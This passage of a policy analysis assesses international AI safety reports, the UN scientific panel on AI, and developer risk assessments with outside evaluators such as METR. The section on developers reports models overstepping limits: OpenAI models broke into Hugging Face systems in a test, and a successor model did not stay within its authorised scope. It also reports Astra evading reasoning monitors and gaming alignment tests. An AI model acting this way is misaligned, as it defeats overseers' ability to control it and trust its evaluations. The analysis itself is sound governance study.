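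The 2026 edition is narrower still. After consulting widely, the writers restricted it to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. They argue that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI can cover broader concerns. A security agency will find sections on cyberattacks and biological weapons. But in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, probably fewer than one person in ten uses AI, and a ministry there may worry more about being left behind. The 2026 edition lacks the interim report's sections on the global AI divide and market concentration.

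Ashwini Vaishnaw, an Indian technology minister, wrote in a foreword to the 2026 edition that AI safety in the Global South depends closely on inclusion and on fair access to computing power and data. He also credited the edition with reviewing the concentration of power, though no section heading mentions it. Bengio told Transformer that too few people pay attention to how AI could create monopolies or help politicians hold on to power.

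The procedures rule out policy recommendations, as did the editors of the Global Biodiversity Assessment. About 50 pages of the 2026 edition describe ways of managing risk, so officials can learn what the options are and how well they work, but not which to choose. This makes the report somewhat less salient, but it protects credibility and legitimacy by keeping the writers out of disputes between governments that disagree about regulation. The protection is weaker for Bengio, because he also argues in interviews for an international agreement on AI. He does so as a researcher and not as chair, but a reader who dislikes the idea may not separate the two roles.

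AI companies know their own systems better than the report's writers do, so they may read the report mainly to learn what regulators will ask about next. Officials in Eastern Europe similarly read acid rain assessments for signs of where European policy was heading.

### Company data and expert disagreement

Companies hold much of the evidence the report's writers need. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, counts 51 notable AI models from industry in 2023 and 15 from universities. By 2022, more than 70 percent of new AI PhDs were going into industry. Pouget and colleagues found that the interim process had no way to use confidential company data. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the 2026 writers acknowledge that developers still keep key information to themselves.

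The writers therefore depend on what companies choose to publish. Several of the main developments they list for 2025, including safety tests that could not rule out help with biological weapons and analyses of how attackers use AI to break into computers, are based largely on company accounts. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also reviewed the draft. An assessment that relies on developers' figures, as the Newfoundland scientists relied on the trawler companies' figures, could miss harms that users notice and companies do not report. Using the companies' data probably makes the findings more credible to the companies themselves.

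Some of the research the report uses has not passed peer review. The interim report acknowledged this and explained that important work on AI often appears outside journals. Leaving that work out would make the assessment out of date as well as incomplete, but including it makes the report rely more on its own checks. The climate panel uses review editors and written replies to reviewers. The 2026 edition's description of its process mentions neither, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether a good objection went unanswered.

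Summaries can also mislead. The press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) said that AI could complete some software tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours". The report's own list of key developments gives half an hour. Both can be true, because an agent may complete short tasks reliably and long ones only occasionally, but someone who reads only the release will see only the much larger number.

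Researchers who doubt extreme risks have a further reason to be wary of the report. Bengio is well known for warning that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and about a quarter of the 2026 writers work at groups that specialise in the risks or governance of advanced AI. However, not all contributors share his view. They include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who argue that AI will spread gradually, as earlier technologies did, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who has forecast only modest gains from it. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and dismisses fears of extinction, is not among the named contributors or reviewers.

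Under the panel's procedures, writers must explain where and why experts disagree, and contributors may record dissent (UK government, *International AI Safety Report*, 2024, a notice about the panel). The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), did both. It reported that some experts thought a slowdown in progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. It also included the Irish nominee's objection that its general tone was "excessively negative".

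The 2026 edition still describes a range of futures, from a plateau to dramatic acceleration, but its contents page no longer lists a section for differing views. The nominees may have had no objections that year, or the writers may have addressed their objections in the text. Either way, a printed objection would probably reassure a sceptic more.

### Nominees and absentees

The panel began with the countries that Britain had invited to Bletchley Park. Each could nominate one member, as could the EU and the United Nations, and later the OECD. Nominees for the 2026 edition came from 29 countries, including China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. More than 160 UN members, including Russia, South Africa, Egypt and Pakistan, had no nominee of their own. Pouget and her co-authors observed that the countries involved in the interim report were largely high-income and that Britain had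 set the procedures on its own.

Many of the nominees are officials. The UK government's list of July 2025 includes an adviser at the EU's AI Office, a director general at Türkiye's industry ministry and a deputy director at Kenya's communications ministry, as well as professors from Brazil, China and India. These officials can take findings directly to policymakers. But the nominees can only advise, so a government that disagrees with the writers cannot block the text. This helps the team publish quickly, but it also gives governments less reason to regard the findings as their own.

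The writers are much less representative. Nearly all of those listed in 2026 work for organisations in Europe or North America. The clearest exception is Ng, whose employer, Concordia AI, is based in Beijing. The climate panel's authors come from a much wider range of countries. A ministry in a developing country could look at the AI report and conclude, as Indian critics did in the dispute over methane, that other people had chosen the questions.

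Civil society now has a larger role in the report. The interim report acknowledged comments from five British organisations, one of them the government's own AI institute. By 2026 the 30 reviewing organisations included the African Centre for Technology Studies and AI Safety Asia. The circle of contributors is still fairly small, since at least five of the 30, including SaferAI and the Alan Turing Institute, also employ people who wrote the report. Another of the 30, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's software industry. Pouget and her co-authors noted that the public had no way to submit views on the interim report. A group that campaigns against facial recognition would have had trouble being heard, and the report does not cover facial recognition.

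### The missing American nominee

Press reports in February 2026 said that the United States had declined to back the new edition, and the published record supports them. The July 2025 list included a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce. The second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) described a panel from 30 countries that November. The 2026 edition lists 29, all but the United States. Bengio confirmed at the launch that American officials had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The publicity for the 2026 edition refers to nominees from more than 30 "countries and international organisations". That count is accurate because it includes the EU, the OECD and the United Nations, but it makes the US absence easy to miss.

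It is less clear what the United States withdrew. No government approves the text, so backing the report amounts to nominating a panel member and letting the country be named as a supporter. A year earlier, the UK government had listed the United States, France and China among the countries behind the mandate.

The framework cannot explain the American withdrawal. Officials may have thought the report irrelevant, unsound or unfair, or they may have had no complaint about its quality and left for other reasons, which the framework allows. The withdrawal alone therefore does not prove that the report had low legitimacy.

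Other events point to a general change in American policy. The United States refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025, as Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It, US Won’t Join International Treaty* reported. The order to leave the climate panel followed in January 2026. At the Delhi summit, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios noted that the meetings' name had changed from "AI Safety" to "AI Impact" and said the international discussion "has evolved", according to SpaceDaily. If he was right, the report's subject was losing its place on the agenda of the summits it serves. However, Britain also refused to sign the Paris declaration and kept running the report, so a government's response to a summit text is weak evidence of what it thinks of the science. The American comments on the report's drafts would be much better evidence.

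Despite this loss, the report can still have influence in the United States. Members of Congress, state governments and companies can judge it for themselves, and many of the writers work at American universities. But the federal government has more direct power over the leading AI developers than any of the 29 governments that remain. If its officials have stopped paying attention, wide support from other countries will only partly make up for that.

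### Circulation and decisions

Most of the evidence of the report's use shows that it reached people. In January 2025, Britain's technology secretary sent the first edition to the chair of a parliamentary committee (Kyle, 2025). The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) summarises that edition for the public, and the government has a similar page for the second. In Kenya, Daystar University hosted a release of the 2026 edition, which The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* covered at length. Part of a panel member's job is to promote the findings in their own country, so some of this attention may come from that promotion rather than independent interest.

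Readers also pick out what suits them. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, highlighted the passages on China's AI safety framework and on voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. This looks like the strategic use of research that McKenzie and her colleagues described, but it also suggests that the newspaper considered the report worth citing.

The phrase "evidence dilemma" has also spread. According to Business Standard's *Why United Nations wants stronger global oversight as AI evolves rapidly*, it appears in the preliminary report that the UN's scientific panel published in July 2026. Bengio may have brought the phrase with him, since Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) identifies him as the panel's co-chair. Its use there is therefore weaker evidence that the International AI Safety Report was changing how people frame the problem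 than if the panel had taken up the idea independently.

None of these examples shows a government adopting, dropping or changing a rule because of the report. The 2026 edition records that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and that a few jurisdictions were turning some of these practices into law. It does not attribute these changes to the report, and several of the companies had promised such frameworks at the Seoul summit, before the first full edition was published. A law that cited the report would be stronger evidence, especially if an earlier draft had lacked the relevant provision.

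It is also early to expect the report to have much influence. If it follows the Harvard project's five-to-ten-year pattern, counting from the 2024 interim edition, the editions that decision makers cite will appear between 2029 and 2034. A delay that long would be especially harmful here, because the evidence dilemma exists due to how much AI can change while governments wait.

Asking users what they think of the report would be quicker than tracing its effect on decisions. The government nominees took part in the process, so they are more likely than others to consider it fair. A survey would therefore also need to include officials from countries without a nominee, safety staff at AI companies, campaigners and sceptical researchers. It should take place before the next edition appears.

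## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

Britain set the procedures for the International AI Safety Report, and only 29 countries have nominees on its panel. The United Nations has since set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It answers to the General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a seat, and it covers AI's benefits as well as its risks. The Harvard researchers did not study the UN panel either, so judging it by salience, credibility and legitimacy again means applying their framework.

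### The rules governments agreed

An advisory body to the UN Secretary-General recommended a scientific panel on AI, and in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments agreed to create one. They took almost another year to settle the details, which are in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

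The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Every year they must publish a report that reviews existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and they can add shorter briefs on particular themes. The report should be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and it can't cover military AI. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. They answer questions in the General Assembly up to twice a year and present the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners that the same resolution created.

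Governments influence who joins the panel but do not approve what it writes. The Secretary-General ran an open call, considered governments' nominations, and proposed 40 names for the Assembly to appoint. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports more than 2,600 candidates. The rules bar UN employees and allow at most two members of the same nationality or affiliation. Candidates had to declare any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep declaring them, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish the declarations.

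### The vote on the members

The United States asked for a recorded vote when the list of 40 panel members reached the General Assembly in February 2026. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 states voted for the list, the United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that American allies in Europe and Asia supported the list, as did Russia and China.

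The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The delegate objected to the UN as host, so better science would not have answered the objection. This is clearer evidence of a legitimacy problem than the unexplained American absence from the International AI Safety Report. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the panel despite their government's vote, because members serve in a personal capacity.

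Supporters of the panel wanted different things from it. Cyprus, speaking for the European Union, said that scientific excellence and independence would be essential to the panel's legitimacy. Britain asked the members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreement. China wanted capacity-building to be a core issue, meaning help for countries to develop the skills and institutions to use AI. Iran said that developing countries must be heard. In the Harvard terms, the Europeans mainly wanted credibility, although they called it legitimacy, while China and Iran wanted salience and legitimacy.

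Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian member, who it said had a management role at a leading state-owned bank. Disclosure alone could not settle this objection, because somebody still has to decide which of a member's ties are disqualifying.

### What each choice gains and risks

The panel's main design choices each serve one quality at some risk to another.

| Design choice | What it serves | What it puts at risk |
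|---|---|---|
| Every UN member can vote on the panel and question its co-chairs | Legitimacy, because no small group of countries controls it | Credibility, if governments seem to choose members for political reasons |
| Topics range from frontier AI to farming and child safety | Salience to governments with different concerns | Credibility, because few members are expert in any one topic |
| Regional balance | Legitimacy in countries that other assessments leave out | Credibility, if specialists think nationality counted for more than expertise |
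| A report every year | Salience, because AI changes quickly | Credibility, because there is less time for checking |
| Scientists write without government approval | Credibility | Legitimacy, because governments need not treat the findings as their own |

The panel's membership is only partly balanced by region. Its 40 members fall into the UN's regional groups as follows, with the United States counted among the Western states.

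| Regional group | Panel members | UN member states |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 29 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 54 |
| Africa | 8 | 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 23 |

Western states have more than one panel member for every two votes they hold in the Assembly, while African states have about one for every seven. Even so, Africa, Asia-Pacific and Latin America supply 22 of the 40 members, a far larger share than they have among the writers of the International AI Safety Report. As with the climate panel's authors, some members work outside their country of nationality. Hoda Heidari, listed under Iran, works at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and Adji Bousso Dieng, listed under Senegal, works at Princeton.

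The panel's broad scope and short schedule make each other's risks worse. The members first met on 3 March 2026 and published a report on 1 July, so they had less than four months to agree on working methods, divide up the subject and write. Their report covers seven domains, so an even split of the work would leave fewer than six members for each. Secretary-General António Guterres had told them their mandate was "intentionally broad" and that they were in a "race against time", according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*.

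### The preliminary report and its reception

In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that AI capabilities were growing faster than people's ability to measure or govern them. It cited estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 percent. The panel also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. If so, most of its readers can't check its technical findings themselves and will have to judge them by who wrote the report and how.

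Readers have little information for making that judgment. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, a critical commentary, complains that the panel named its donors but did not disclose how much they gave or on what conditions, and that it published no declarations of individual members' interests. The commentary does not claim that donors influenced the findings. But secrecy about advisers' interests can itself create suspicion, as the World Health Organization found during the 2009 pandemic. The panel could publish the amounts and the declarations without changing the report.

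The same commentary criticises how the panel handled disagreement. The panel's task is to record scientific disagreement as well as consensus, but the report presents a "broad consensus" and adds that no member necessarily endorses every point, so readers can't tell whether all 40 members accepted a particular warning or five of them objected. Named dissents would have been more useful, especially on how likely AI is to escape human control, where specialists differ widely.

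Some officials overstated what the panel had done. In the United Nations press release, technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill said the report had put the unequal effects of AI on the record and described them as "independently verified". But the panel reviews existing research, and its members did not have time to repeat the studies they cited.

The Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, five days after the report came out. This was only a modest improvement on the three days that delegates in Jakarta had to use the Global Biodiversity Assessment before their meeting ended. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's web page, *Preliminary Report*, offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French. According to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the two-day programme set aside one hour for presenting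 the report.

Attendance counts differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. By either count, the panel has access to many more governments than the International AI Safety Report does.

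The consultations before the meeting gave unusually direct evidence of what the panel's audiences wanted. Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue*. Governments put capacity-building first, while most researchers, companies and campaigners put safety first. This supports the UN's choice of a broad scope, because a report only about the dangers of advanced AI would have missed many governments' main concern.

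It is harder to show that the report changed the discussion. The Dialogue's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists their areas of "emerging convergence", including the view that countries need capacity and not just access to AI. The panel had written much the same in July. But governments had asked for capacity-building before they saw the report, so the panel and the delegates may only have been responding to the same concerns. The co-chairs also wrote that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

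The panel has little time to build influence before governments decide its future. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and governments will review the Global Digital Compact that September. The General Assembly can use the review to decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. By then the panel will have presented only two reports. By the Harvard project's estimate, the panel might not have much influence before 2031.

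### Two bodies instead of one

In 2024, before governments had settled the panel's form, the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on how to organise international assessments of AI. In the resulting paper, Pouget and colleagues argue that no single body can do everything that governments and scientists want from one.

They base their argument on three conflicts. A narrow report on advanced AI would frustrate countries that worry more about missing AI's benefits, but a broad one would take longer and give governments more to disagree about. Relying on peer-reviewed research would exclude much of the latest evidence, which companies hold, but using company data requires careful checks for conflicts of interest. Independent scientists can work quickly, but governments are more likely to accept findings they helped write.

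Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two bodies. The UN would run a broad process modelled on the climate panel, in which governments and scientists would write reports together over several years. A separate group of mostly independent scientists would publish a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI. Its host might be the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD or the International Science Council, an association of scientific organisations. Each body would give up one quality to protect another. However, the UN process could use the scientists' technical work, and the scientists could gain political standing from the link with the UN.

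The original proposal warned that a purely scientific process under the UN could weaken the material on risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from governments' involvement. The General Assembly created something closer to that process than to what was proposed. Two bodies now exist, but both publish yearly reports by independent scientists, and neither asks governments to agree on the wording. They differ mainly in scope. We therefore cannot tell from the current arrangement whether the original proposal would have worked.

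Dividing the subject between assessments can help. For example, the International AI Safety Report could drop bias and privacy in 2026 because the UN panel might take them up.

Opponents of a policy could use one report against the other. A government that dislikes a warning in the yearly report could say that the UN's version is milder and more representative. So far there is little to support that argument, because the UN panel also warned that people lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous AI. But Yoshua Bengio chairs the yearly report and co-chairs the UN panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, so agreement between the two is less reassuring than agreement between separate teams would be.

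Pouget and colleagues recommend overlapping advisers and staff to help the two bodies coordinate, but this overlap also makes the bodies more likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that each body's report has a 20 percent chance of wrongly playing down a danger. If the teams make mistakes independently, there is a 36 percent chance that at least one report does so, which gives opponents something to quote, but only a 4 percent chance that both do. If the teams share so many experts and sources that they always make the same mistakes, both chances are 20 percent. The reports no longer contradict each other, but they are five times as likely to both play down the danger.

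Governments can handle several sources. They checked the RAINS acid rain model against two others in a common task force, where other delegates would have immediately questioned anyone who quoted only the most convenient result. There is no comparable forum for the AI reports. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, suggests using the Global Dialogue to connect the UN panel with the International AI Safety Report and other efforts, including a forthcoming report from the Global South.

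Merging the two bodies would not stop governments from choosing the science they prefer. The United States declined to back the International AI Safety Report and voted against the UN panel, so it does not need to cite one against the other. China supports the UN process but also wants to build alternative institutions for AI governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

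### Other designs

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) would give AI researchers the leading role, through their field's leading conference. Rishi Bommasani, who has also written for the International AI Safety Report, distinguishes producing evidence, bringing it together, and working out what scientists agree on. Research is plentiful, with over 25,000 submissions to NeurIPS in 2025, and the International AI Safety Report already brings evidence together. But Bommasani, writing before the UN set up its panel, found no established process for forming a consensus. He argues that NeurIPS could fill this gap because of its reputation and attendance, which exceeded 16,000 people in 2024.

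A consensus formed at NeurIPS would probably be highly credible to AI researchers. Bommasani also expects it to be legitimate, by which he means that the participants are scientists and other scientists can easily join. But a ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta would have no part in choosing the questions, and the Global Biodiversity Assessment had the same weakness. AI companies also provide much of the conference's funding and attendance, though Bommasani thinks its organisers can manage this through conflict-of-interest rules. The proposal seems more useful as a source for the existing assessments than as a replacement for them.

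Bommasani warns that parallel attempts to form a consensus can fragment it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, is more favorable to having several models of the same risk. If models with different assumptions agree, people can be more confident in the result, and if they disagree, the difference shows which assumptions matter most. The two positions are compatible if several groups estimate the risks and one body explains how their results compare.

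The workshop participants saw the appeal of giving that job to a body like the climate panel, but doubted that copying it would work. They thought its need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that wanted cautious estimates. An AI panel would also face companies with a commercial reason to play down the risks of their products. These are expert opinions, and the participants did not measure how much government approval had changed any climate finding. They acknowledged that a small specialist body might work better but struggle to win trust or get the information it needs.

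The UN chose to keep scientific assessment separate from policy decisions. While governments were negotiating the panel's rules, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that the panel's reports be objective and technocratic rather than political. The United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* describes the panel as a foundation for global governance that does not prescribe policy directly. This separation protects scientists from having to choose between governments' interests, but it is hard to maintain. In its first report, the panel wrote that realising AI's benefits safely "requires dedicated investments and policies", which is close to a recommendation. The American delegate told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" new technologies, although the panel has no power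 to regulate. Linking the panel to a Dialogue that must seek common priorities for AI governance makes its findings more useful to negotiators, but also makes suspicions about regulation harder to dispel.

Participants in the risk-modelling workshop also questioned fixed publication dates. They generally thought experts should update a model when the evidence changes substantially, for example after a much more capable AI system appears or attackers use a new method. An annual report alone would often be late. The UN panel can respond sooner through its thematic briefs, which it had begun publishing by November 2026.

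## AI developers' own risk assessments and outside evaluators

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel get much of their information about advanced AI from the companies that build it. Those companies publish two main kinds of assessment, system cards and risk reports. A developer issues a system card with a new model to describe how it tested the model, what it found and which safeguards it added. In a risk report, which usually covers several models, the developer argues for a conclusion about how likely they are to contribute to a catastrophe.

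In both cases the company that decides on a release also assesses the risks, so these documents are at least as embedded as the Canadian fisheries department's cod estimates. Applying the Harvard framework to them, as to the two international reports, extends it beyond the cases it was based on.

### From test results to a release

OpenAI has described the evaluations in its system cards as "one part of our decision-making about model safety and deployment", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, if a model reaches a High level of a dangerous capability, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group,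 a group of company leaders, recommends which safeguards to use.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a goal. The testers used automated benchmarks and expert assessments. Astra got a perfect score on one benchmark, but the testers worried that its training data might have contained some of the answers. So they built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

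OpenAI's posts and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) give the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level | Slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 28 August | New security requirements for training were in place | Restarted a large training run it had held back |
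| 1 September | Astra met the Critical threshold, and its safeguards were good enough for release | Announced that only a small group of testers would at first have its advanced cyber capabilities |
| 3 September | Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's | Released Astra broadly, with automatic monitoring of tasks that use tools |

This is good evidence that an internal assessment can delay and restrict a product, although the assessment was not the only cause. In July, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and later posts. In late September, according to press reports, OpenAI also shelved the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within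 its authorised scope in internal tests.

The rules define the Critical level fairly precisely, but they leave "sufficiently" to judgment. In tests of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59 percent. But if every attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance should be lower because OpenAI has other protections, including classifiers that look for misuse. The company itself decides how low it has to be.

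OpenAI can also change its own safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework while applying it to Astra. OpenAI had sensible reasons to revise the framework, since the models had changed a great deal, but nobody outside the company had a vote on the revision.

### Persuasive inside, doubtful outside

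A system card or risk report has at least two audiences, which are likely to judge it quite differently. The entries below are inferences from how the companies work, not results from a survey of either audience.

| | The company's decision makers | Regulators, customers and the public |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | High, because it answers the question their own policy asks before a release | Mixed, because it often arrives at or after the release and may not cover the risks they care about |
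| Credibility | High, because they know the testers and can see the full results | Lower, because they cannot repeat most of the tests and the company benefits from a favourable answer |
| Legitimacy | High, because they wrote the policy and chose the assessors | Low, because they had no say in the thresholds or in how much risk to accept |

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The model had already done too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to rule anything out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, examined the argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

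The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was a chance of less than 50 percent, so employees who thought the chance was 1 percent and those who thought it was 49 percent would have given the same answer. Five of the 16 participants initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never answered the question directly. METR also thought the survey's wording might nudge people towards low answers, since it referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".

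METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its reasons came largely from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use in which no one had credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. The report may have been good enough for Anthropic because its managers worked with the model and its developers every day, so a rough survey only had to confirm what they already believed. An outsider with only the survey would have had much less reason to believe it.

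Outsiders can reasonably trust some of a company's findings more than others. OpenAI delayed and restricted its own product by placing Astra at the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI also warned customers that the new safeguards might stop legitimate work. A company has little reason to invent a finding with these consequences, although a reputation for building the most capable model also attracts business. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports another unwelcome result, that Astra sometimes evaded the systems that monitor its reasoning when testers told it to. The favourable finding, that the remaining risk was low enough, most needs an outside check because the release depended on it.

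Even a willing outsider would find it hard to check that finding. An accountant can compare a company's books with accounting standards, but AI has no equivalent standards. Jackson and colleagues point out that the European Union's code of practice asks developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term, and that experts don't agree on what qualifies. Ajeya Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training has taught a model to do well on those tests. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on judgments that others can't inspect.

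### Access, payment and the right to publish

The outside evaluators differ widely in what they can see and say.

| Evaluator | Access | Who pays | Publication | Who has a hold over it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, reviews of Anthropic's risk reports up to October 2026 | Internal versions of the reports and, in some cases, answers to questions | Donors | Anthropic could redact or veto the review | Donors, and Anthropic through access |
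| METR, study of research speed at Anthropic | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Donors | Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR could say that it had | The same |
| METR, team inside Anthropic | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Donors | No veto, only narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | The same |
| Accenture | Still under discussion | Anthropic | More limited than METR's for now | Anthropic, as its client |
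| UK AI Security Institute | What each developer agrees to provide | British taxpayers | Developers include some results in system cards | British ministers and Parliament |

According to its *Featured Research*, METR does not accept payment for risk assessments, though companies give it free access to their models. In August 2026 it announced that donors had committed about $71 million. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* lists the UK AI Security Institute among METR's funders, so the two evaluators are not entirely separate.

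METR depends on companies for access. Its website lists 22 assessments of AI systems and companies, 19 of which it carried out in partnership with a developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download and test. If an evaluator loses the goodwill of a closed model's developer, it may be able to test very little.

A veto can mislead readers even if every published review is honest. Suppose evaluators carry out 100 reviews and find a serious problem in 20, and companies block half of those 20. Readers see 90 reviews, 10 of which report a serious problem, and will conclude that the rate is about 11 percent when it is actually 20 percent. Anthropic never used its veto in the reviews METR has published, and it let METR tell people that the February review was under way. The disclosure was a useful safeguard because an outsider could have noticed if the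 review had never appeared.

METR said in May that it wanted to limit companies to redactions. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions. The next day Anthropic announced it had given up its veto over METR's embedded team. The negotiations had begun earlier, so the proposal may not have caused the change, but Anthropic accepted much of what METR wanted.

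Six METR employees now have desks, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of the design because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic has reason to worry, since earlier in 2026 attackers stole a METR access key for public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, according to its *Updates*.

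Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published five days after the October announcement, was still done under older terms, based only on the internal report and subject to a veto.

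Accenture, a consulting firm, will evaluate Anthropic's models through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, which gives it practical knowledge of how its use goes wrong, but also a reason to want AI companies as partners. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

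Other promises are much less definite. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that his company would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, but by mid-October OpenAI had not presented a plan. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies that signed the White House accord that month pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company would face no legal penalty under it for choosing a friendly auditor or none.

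Illinois law will require audits from 2028. A legal requirement makes it harder for a company to end an arrangement it dislikes, but an audit still needs a standard to measure the company against. It also matters who chooses and pays the auditor, and whether the public can read the result. Critics of private AI auditors point to accounting, where firms have had conflicts of interest because their clients pay them, and argue that only government regulation is adequate.

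### Answering to both sides

METR does much of the work of a boundary organization. It puts outsiders' questions to a company's researchers, explains technical evidence to people who can't see it, and negotiates over what must stay secret. In September 2026, its president also submitted written testimony to the US Senate on incidents involving AI agents.

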